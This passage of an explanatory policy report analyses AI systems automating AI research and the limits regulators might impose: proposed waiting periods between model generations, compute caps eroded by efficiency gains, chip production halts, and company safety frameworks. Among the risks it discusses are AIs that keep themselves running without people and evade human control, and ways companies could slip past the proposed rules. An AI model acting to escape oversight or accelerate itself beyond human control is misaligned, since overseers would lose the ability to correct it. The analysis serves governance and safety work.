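| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

When r is above 1, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 20 months if r is 2. No real process can do this, because there is a limit to how much capability a chip can provide, and r should fall as software approaches that limit.

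Nobody knows r for frontier AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

A ceiling can be unsafe even when r is low, because handing research to a vast number of AI workers would greatly speed up progress at the start. Suppose software doubled every 12 months before automation, and automation cuts the first doubling to six weeks. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes longer, but the first five still take about 15 months in total instead of five years. Regulators who had planned for five years would face most of the problem they would face in an explosion.

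### Whether chips would hold the loop back

Critics of this model point out that researchers have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works, and experiments take chips and time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 for thinking and coding and 40 for running experiments. An AI that does the thinking and coding 12 times as fast cuts the project to 45 days. Even if the AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so it can go at most 2.5 times as fast.

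Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that Anthropic saw chips, power grids and bandwidth, rather than intelligence, as possible limits on progress.

The reply is that better researchers also need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones, stop failures early and learn more from small models. Each gain in efficiency also shortens the next experiment on the same chips. If AI halved the experiment time in the example, the project would take 25 days, a quarter of the original time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in a January 2026 report, quoted by Mint, that faster progress may mean "those bottlenecks are soon overcome".

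The strength of this reply depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Some methods improve a small model but not a frontier model, and the only reliable way to test those is expensive. If most future gains are like that, whoever controls the chips can still control the pace of progress. If most are like the ones Karpathy's agent found, a company could make a lot of progress with the hardware it already has.

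### Ways past a ceiling

AI that does AI research could carry systems past several kinds of limit, including a cap on training compute, because better methods let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of FLOP. Methods were already improving without AI's help, but AI may make them improve much faster. In OpenAI's post on perplexity, Pachocki argues that the real step change may come when AI does algorithmic research on pretraining, even if people still run the rest of the process. He thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances, like the recent run of mathematical results from OpenAI's models, is conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. He doubts that alignment research would keep up.

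Even if a rule limits pretraining, AI can still get more capability out of existing models. An agent can write better tools and prompts, build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and test which combination works best. This usually takes much less computation than pretraining, so anyone with a capable agent and an open-weight model can try it, not just frontier companies.

If a rule covers only the models a company releases, the company can keep a stronger one and use it for research. Fist and Khan write that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models at Anthropic, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

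As AI progress speeds up, the same delay before release leaves the public further behind. If progress is twice as fast, an internal model with a three-month lead is as far ahead as one with a six-month lead used to be. A ceiling on released models would not slow AI systems' work on AI research, because that work happens inside the company. Anthropic's recent pause on general releases doesn't slow it either, since the company's internal research continues.

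### What the companies' records show

The best measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees and saw figures on training compute, the efficiency of training methods, spending on AI agents, and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace, and the effects of AI and other causes add together, then without AI it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be making its progress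 about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Allowing for wider uncertainty, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look higher by comparison. But METR may have underestimated how much further automation will add.

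Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to trust METR on an important question.

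Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who now works at OpenAI, mentions people working in AI who were not persuaded. Some pointed to the redactions, and others argued that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But spending on compute also buys chips for experiments and for running AI assistants, so more chips could still partly explain the acceleration.

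Employees report much larger effects than METR found. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In the hypothetical 100-day project above, 12-fold faster thinking and coding could still give only about a twofold gain overall.

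Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that researchers get more than twice as much done, if each new line is as useful as an old one. AI often writes long-winded code, so that assumption may well be wrong, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Respondents to a separate METR survey (2026) thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 but its speed by 3, which suggests that people do some extra work mainly because it has become easy.

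Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to them. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

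On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The lab released several models in the six weeks or so between the two statements, so things may have changed. The October statement is better evidence for the period it covers because it rests on figures, while the November one rests on an interview.

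Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. But he says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models.

The three companies agree that AI helps with the research and that people still direct it, but they differ on whether that help has made capabilities rise faster. Anthropic's acceleration is the best documented. None of these figures is an estimate of r, because r describes a loop that AI runs alone on a fixed number of chips, and the figures describe research that people and AI do together on a growing number.

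The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has still moved its forecast earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so their forecast should not count as separate confirmation of findings like METR's.

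### A wait before each model may help build the next

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve its successors. It is one of five principles he wants Congress to write into law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the wait would last about 60 to 90 days and apply to frontier models whose capabilities had risen substantially. The responsible agency could extend it.

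Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, starting when training ends, for its own models that advance the frontier. Staff may still use such a model for security and safety research during the wait, once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait before a new model starts work on its successor to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from running away. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it influences the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei thinks even a short delay is enough to stop a new model from starting on its successor at once, and Anthropic may lengthen its own delay over time.

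Suppose today's model needs 120 days to build a successor, and each new model works twice as fast as the one before. The generations then take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on. This endless series adds up to 240 days, so in theory the loop passes every possible ceiling in about eight months. A rule that makes each new model wait 75 days before it starts work would slow this down, provided nobody else does the work in the meantime. Every later generation would then take at least 75 days, so there could be at most five a year, however fast the research itself becomes.

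| Day on which each new model is ready | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait, research stops | 75-day wait, older models continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 180 | 194 | 255 | 218 |
| Third | 210 | 238 | 360 | 278 |
| Fifth | 233 | 289 | 533 | 345 |
| Tenth | 240 | 366 | 915 | 407 |

The last column shows the proposal's main weakness. The rule would bar only the newest model from capability research, so older models could keep working. When the first new model is ready on day 120, today's model immediately starts work on the second. It completes 75 of the required 120 days' work before the first new model's wait ends, and the first new model does the rest in 22.5 days. The older models then finish the third model before the second is allowed to do any capability research.

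The company reaches its tenth model on day 407, in less than half the time it would need if research stopped during each 75-day study period. By then, new models are arriving less than 75 days apart. People still get 75 days to study each model, but on day 407 they have six to study at once.

Real generations will not shrink this neatly, because training runs take time and chips. But Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months. At that rate, one or two newer models could be ready before a 75-day wait on the first ended.

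A stricter law could forbid a company to begin its next large training run until the wait on its last model had ended. That would restore the minimum time between generations, but it would be much more restrictive, since it would stop human researchers as well as AI from putting their ideas into a new frontier model. Older models could still collect improvements during the wait, so each generation might be a bigger jump than the last.

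The definitions would matter too. If only a substantial rise in capability triggers the wait, a company could avoid it by training a series of models, each slightly better than the last. A law could prevent this by comparing every model with the last one that was subject to the wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A program that finds mistakes in training data might make a model both safer and more capable, and the company would choose which purpose to report.

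Freedom Bunker notes that a 60-to-90-day wait is a large share of any American lab's lead. The wait matters less among companies under the same law. If one company finishes a model 60 days before another and both must wait 75 days, the first can still use its model 60 days earlier. The objection is much stronger when the competitors are foreign. If Chinese developers ran the same loop without waiting, three to five waits of 75 days would use up an American lead of 6 to 12 months.

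### Preparing to slow down

According to Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 people from every US frontier AI company have signed "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' open letter of July 2026. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A government could develop the means to slow down without ever using them. OpenAI and Anthropic posted in support of the letter.

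Fist and Khan defend that distinction. They argue that the tools would take time to build, and that some would do little harm if the danger proved overblown. They don't claim that full automation is certain or that governments should slow AI now, and they accept that slowing it could delay cures and other benefits. They also list reasons why progress might continue at its present rate, including shortages of compute and data, and skills that fail to carry over from mathematics to less tidy work.

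Fist and Khan worry mainly that automated research could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave people with less oversight of how models are developed. They cannot rule out that once AI runs its own research, jumps as large as Claude Mythos's in attacking software will come every week or even every day. Defenders can patch some software that quickly, but if the new ability is designing viruses, nobody can equip a country with protective masks in a week. A company far ahead of everyone else could also gain great power over its rivals and the public.

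They suggest that well-prepared governments might manage these risks while AI advances faster and spreads more widely than it does today. This makes their case more attractive to people who want AI's benefits soon, but it also means that supporters of a permanent ceiling cannot count them as allies.

Several critics thought the companies were bluffing. When Anthropic called in June for an option to slow or pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the call wasn't genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never slow down. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, called it "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Events have since weakened both criticisms. Musk endorsed Amodei's appeal in September, although he doubted that research would slow, and Anthropic's delay to its next model has a real cost. Neither shows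 that the companies would accept a long slowdown.

*Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional) agrees that people must keep practical control of AI development and supports laws to ensure it. But it distinguishes the loss of that control from "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input to making more of itself, as iron tools are for making iron. AI developers have long used AI to improve AI, and the piece warns that alarm about this loop could lead governments to treat all such use as harmful. The objection applies to a waiting period, which would stop human researchers from using the newest model as an assistant even if they made every decision themselves.

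A rule could instead require people to approve each important step. That would interfere less with ordinary research, but it would be harder to enforce than a waiting period, which has a date that an inspector can check. A tired employee who approves a thousand AI suggestions a day could comply with the rule without really being in control.

Using the option would also depend on knowing what is happening inside the companies. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic's unreleased models made it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The scores of the public models alone could have supported that account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration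 already under way. Zvi wants Congress to obtain the full METR report, by subpoena if necessary.

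## Why a fixed compute limit weakens over time

A cap on training compute is the easiest limit on AI to check, but it holds only one factor steady. What a training run achieves depends on its effective compute:

E(t) = C × A(t)

C is the training compute, and A(t) is algorithmic efficiency in year t relative to a base year. If efficiency grows by a factor of g every year, then A(t) = gᵗ, and a run at the cap after t years is equivalent to a base-year run that uses C × gᵗ compute.

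*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, a run at that cap is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in base-year terms after one year, 9 × 10²⁴ after two and 2.7 × 10²⁵ after three. After three years, developers who comply can therefore train models about as capable as a cap 27 times higher would have allowed at the start. Scher and colleagues accept this and expect models trained at the cap to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time such a treaty takes effect.

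### How fast methods improve

The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

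*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a higher figure by a different method. It combines the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then measures how much capability rose with training compute alone within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shared the same methods. The slope was 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models improved by a further 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain, so the yearly gain in efficiency was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. This estimate is very sensitive to the slope. The gain is 4× with the slope from Llama 2 and 20× with the slope from Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×.

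Anson Ho, who led that work, has since raised his estimate to include post-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he puts the gain at about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. The table applies his range to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of a run at the cap after three years | Time until it matches a base-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
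|---|---|---|
| 2× (bottom of Ho's range) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| 3× (estimate for 2012 to 2023) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| 50× (top of Ho's range) | 1.25 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 years |

The largest training runs now use about 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Ho's best guess is that within two years, developers could train equally capable models under a cap a hundred times lower. AI that speeds up research on training methods could make this happen sooner.

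*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a still higher estimate. Scher measured how quickly the least compute any model had needed to reach a given benchmark score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across score levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was 57×. Single levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000×, which suggests the method is very noisy. Scher's overall guess is 20×. Commenters objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference.

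Smaller models also catch up quickly because developers can train them on the outputs of stronger ones. Under a worldwide cap, developers could do this with today's frontier models until the capped models matched them, but nobody would be training stronger models to use next. The capped models would probably approach today's frontier quickly and then improve more slowly.

### Whether a cap would slow the research too

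Researchers need compute to test ideas, so a cap might also slow the research that weakens it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI examined how much compute past ideas had taken. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he read the original paper, added up the FLOP for every model trained for that paper, and worked out how fast the hardware was.

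Many of the 36 ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the ideas took almost no training compute because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of these needed many chips to test.

Barnett then counted how many of the ideas would have fitted under various compute caps. About half would have fitted under a cap equal to the computation that went into GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s, Nvidia chips that are common in AI data centres. He concludes that neither caps alone nor US export controls on chips are likely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

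These counts leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research used more compute than the papers report, but researchers who had less compute would use it more carefully. Among ideas that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the total grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, a typical idea of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A cap at that level could start to slow research if it covered everything a research group computed. A cap on each training run would slow it less, since the group could do many smaller runs.

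*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason to expect a cap to hold. The researchers took a small modern transformer, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 10×, and adding estimates for others from the literature kept the total below 100×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had implied a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

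They attribute most of the gap to scale. When they compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending that trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Much of what looked like steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from a few ideas whose benefits grew with compute. If so, holding compute fixed would remove much of the gain.

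Forethought calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold had runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. After three years at the slower rate, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would match a 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP run at the starting efficiency, a quarter of the figure if efficiency tripled every year.

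Other small experiments point to slow progress at a fixed scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Efficiency rose by only 1.57× a year. Over the whole period, better data multiplied efficiency by 12 and better model designs by 3.7. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds a gain of about 1.6× a year when the data and model size stay the same.

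These rates don't apply directly to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is at least 100,000 times larger than any of the experiments. Under that cap, researchers could still test ideas that need 10²² or 10²³ FLOP to show a benefit. The evidence that scale matters is also weaker than it looks. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their estimates for large models extrapolate far beyond the data, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect and found it negligible.

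DeepSeek-V3 shows how far developers can cut training compute when chips are short. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best in large models. Josephson expects hardware limits to slow progress without halting it, and the evidence on compute caps seems to support the same conclusion. Once capped models have caught up with today's frontier, efficiency gains of 2× or 3× a year at the cap are easier to defend than 10×. Even 2× a year would multiply the effective compute of a permitted run by about a thousand in ten years.

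### Capability that needs no larger run

A model can also become more capable without a larger training run, most simply by reasoning longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as separate from better training methods because it adds no training compute. Ho estimates that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as they would have with ten times more training compute.

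Long reasoning costs money each time someone uses it, which limits it more than any cap does, but that limit is weakening too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at 13× a year. At that rate, a result that costs a hundred times too much today becomes affordable in less than two years. Part of the fall comes from better models, so a cap on training would slow it somewhat. Regulators could also limit large-scale inference, but *Beyond Training* points out that a rule based on the amount of computation would weaken in the same way as a cap on training.

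Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to pretrain it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore allow developers to keep improving today's frontier models unless it also counted the original training. Counting it would prevent this, but would also forbid small, harmless adjustments, such as teaching a model hospital vocabulary.

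Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation transfers existing capability to models that need less compute but does little to exceed the teacher's capability, so it matters most for a limit set well below the current frontier.

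Training spread over many sites could make a compute cap harder to enforce. Governments expect to enforce caps by watching large data centres, and if developers could train a frontier model on many small clusters, governments would have to watch those too. A law could still count the total computation across all sites, and spreading it out wouldn't make the same amount of computation produce a more capable model.

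### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so some years from now. It assumes a system that caps training, gathers chips in monitored data centres, restricts some research, and allows existing models to keep running. It describes 15 developments that could make such a system unworkable and rates how easily each could be undone.

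Barnett considers four of them reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, among them the spread of chips to places nobody tracks and the arrival of good methods for training across many sites. The remaining five are almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in training methods
- new approaches that need far less training compute, including longer reasoning
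- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of an AI that can keep itself running without people

A dangerous model is much harder to control once it has been trained, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer that deleted such a model could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained. Governments would then have to monitor how people used even small clusters, instead of a limited number of large data centres.

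Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad enough to include models that could substantially help to build a directly harmful one. He assumes that existing models do not qualify, but METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research makes that debatable. If today's best models meet the definition, governments have already missed the easiest time to act and would need to monitor inference from the start.

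Barnett also thinks that compute controls would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP at base-year efficiency, a year-long run on that card could reach it after a little over nine years of efficiency tripling annually, or four and a half years of it growing tenfold annually. The date would be later if the best methods work only at large scale.

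Nobody can confidently predict any of these points, so Barnett advises governments to act early. He wants them to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to tell training from inference, require companies to report what their models can do, and open talks between the United States and China. An argument from unseen danger could justify almost any measure at any time, but it is more persuasive here because these steps would not stop AI development and would also be useful for milder rules. They still have drawbacks. For example, Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would then have to rent from the large cloud companies.

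### Keeping a cap tight

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the cap after t years would have to be 10²⁴/gᵗ FLOP to keep a run's effective compute at 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years, the cap would be 3.7 × 10²² FLOP if efficiency triples each year and 10²¹ FLOP if it rises tenfold each year.

A falling cap would soon restrict ordinary research. Scher and colleagues would let anyone train below 10²² FLOP without approval, but the cap would sink to that level in about four years if it fell 3× a year, or two years at 10×. Hardware limits would have to fall too. The proposed treaty would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% of their top speed, these chips perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Once the cap reached that figure, after 18 months at 3× or eight months at 10×, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters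 as well. Nobody knows how fast the cap would need to fall, so officials would have to estimate the rate from tests of new models and persuade every signatory to accept each reduction.

Governments could also restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose, using interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers to catch violations. Barnett thinks some such restriction would probably be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. He notes that fairly few people can advance the frontier, which would make a secret programme hard to staff. That obstacle disappears if AI can do the research.

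This is probably the most objectionable remedy, because officials would decide which questions scientists may study. Methods that make dangerous models cheaper to train often do the same for useful ones. It would also be hard to decide what to ban. Patel and Han found that most of the gain at small scale came from better data, so a ban on new algorithms would miss much of the progress unless it also covered people who filter and clean text.

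Forethought argues that if gains depend on scale, a firm cap on training runs would do more by itself, and the case for banning research would be weaker. It is sceptical of the opposite plan, in *AI 2040*, which would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. Its concern is that larger runs make good ideas easier to spot. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by such a wide margin that researchers could hardly overlook it.

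A third option is to stop making more AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) points out that production depends on a few dozen advanced factories, and that rival states could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. It rates the technology for this as ready, but ways of monitoring consumer computers as far from ready. According to the paper, a production moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough.

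Halting chip production would be expensive for everyone who uses AI, because the chips that train new models also run existing ones. Hospitals and software companies would compete for a fixed and ageing supply. Researchers could also keep using existing chips, and half of the ideas in Barnett's catalogue would have needed no more than eight of them. A production halt can therefore complement a cap on training but not replace it.

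### Whether lifting a cap would cause a jump

Chips made while a cap is in force can still be used after it ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* gives the example of a five-year ban on AI progress. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and capabilities may jump back to their old trend. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that such a jump could concentrate immense power in one or a few AIs. It also argues that a pause would drive research underground and leave alignment researchers with only weaker models to study.

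This overhang is larger when the cap is lower. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose developers can afford runs of 10²⁶ FLOP when a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect, and the largest run they can afford grows at the same rate as chip sales. After three years, they could afford 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If governments then lifted the cap all at once, the largest run could grow 1,600-fold. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could grow only 16-fold.

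Better methods add less than people often assume to the jump in capability when a compute cap ends, because developers can use most new methods as soon as they find them. This is also why the cap weakens over time. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on log-perplexity would forbid the better model that a new method produced. Some methods, however, work only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms improve AI only while there is enough training compute to use them. Developers would gain nothing from such methods under the cap and a great deal once it ended. But Gundlach and colleagues note that these methods are hard to recognise in small experiments, so researchers would miss some of them while the cap lasted.

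There is little historical evidence for a jump in capability. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for precedents and found none. One reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. This is a good objection, but it assumes that chipmakers would keep investing as heavily if their largest customers could no longer train bigger models. Demand for inference might be enough to sustain that investment.

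Even a real overhang would not show that a cap does harm. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people often don't say whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less helpful than it appears. In the example above, AI after the cap would at most catch up with where it would have been without the cap, so no level of capability would arrive earlier. The cap would be harmful only if people learned more from living with steadily improving AI than they could from the extra years, or if the sudden change at the end did more damage than the delay prevented. Both are possible, especially if governments wasted the time.

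The effects of ending the cap depend heavily on how it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether developers would catch up with the old trend or only resume their old pace, and whether governments would lift the limit gradually. Governments can decide only the second question. If they let the cap rise tenfold a year, developers would need a little over three years to use up the 1,600-fold increase, and governments could stop raising it if a new model alarmed them. If the agreement collapsed, governments would lose that control because every developer could use its stockpiled chips at once.

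## Company and legal thresholds that trigger safeguards or a halt

A compute cap weakens over time because developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computation. An if-then rule avoids that problem by setting the threshold at a specific ability. If tests show that a model has that ability, the developer must add specified safeguards or stop. The leading AI companies have written such rules for themselves, and legislators are deciding how much of them to turn into law.

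### How an if-then rule works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a typical threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For models that reach it, Anthropic commits to filtering dangerous requests, exempting only trusted users, paying outsiders to find ways past the filters, and protecting the weights from theft. These safeguards limit how the model is used but don't remove the ability. If the policy instead required proof that no user could ever get past the filters, the threshold would become a ceiling on capability, because no company could supply that proof.

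Developers also need enough warning to build the safeguards. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a dangerous threshold. In the company's illustration of ordinary progress, effective compute rises ninefold a year, with better methods alone accounting for a threefold rise. At that rate, developers would use up a sixfold buffer in just under ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last just under five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

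### What three companies require

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities count | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, evading human control |
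| What must happen | Stated protections and a published analysis of the risk | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | A documented argument that the risk is acceptable, and tighter security for the weights |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
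| When it must stop | Only in certain competitive situations | Until it judges the safeguards sufficient | Until its governance bodies accept the argument |

All three leave the final decision inside the company. At OpenAI, for instance, the internal safety group only makes recommendations, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains.

Anthropic may be closest to reaching its threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as reached if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval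 extending well above 2. Anthropic clarified in July that a steady pace would not count, even if AI were compensating for a slowdown in everything else.

A model that reaches this threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are a few months apart and at least one is careless, which is roughly how Amodei describes the industry. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks,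 its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve.

### How the promises to pause changed

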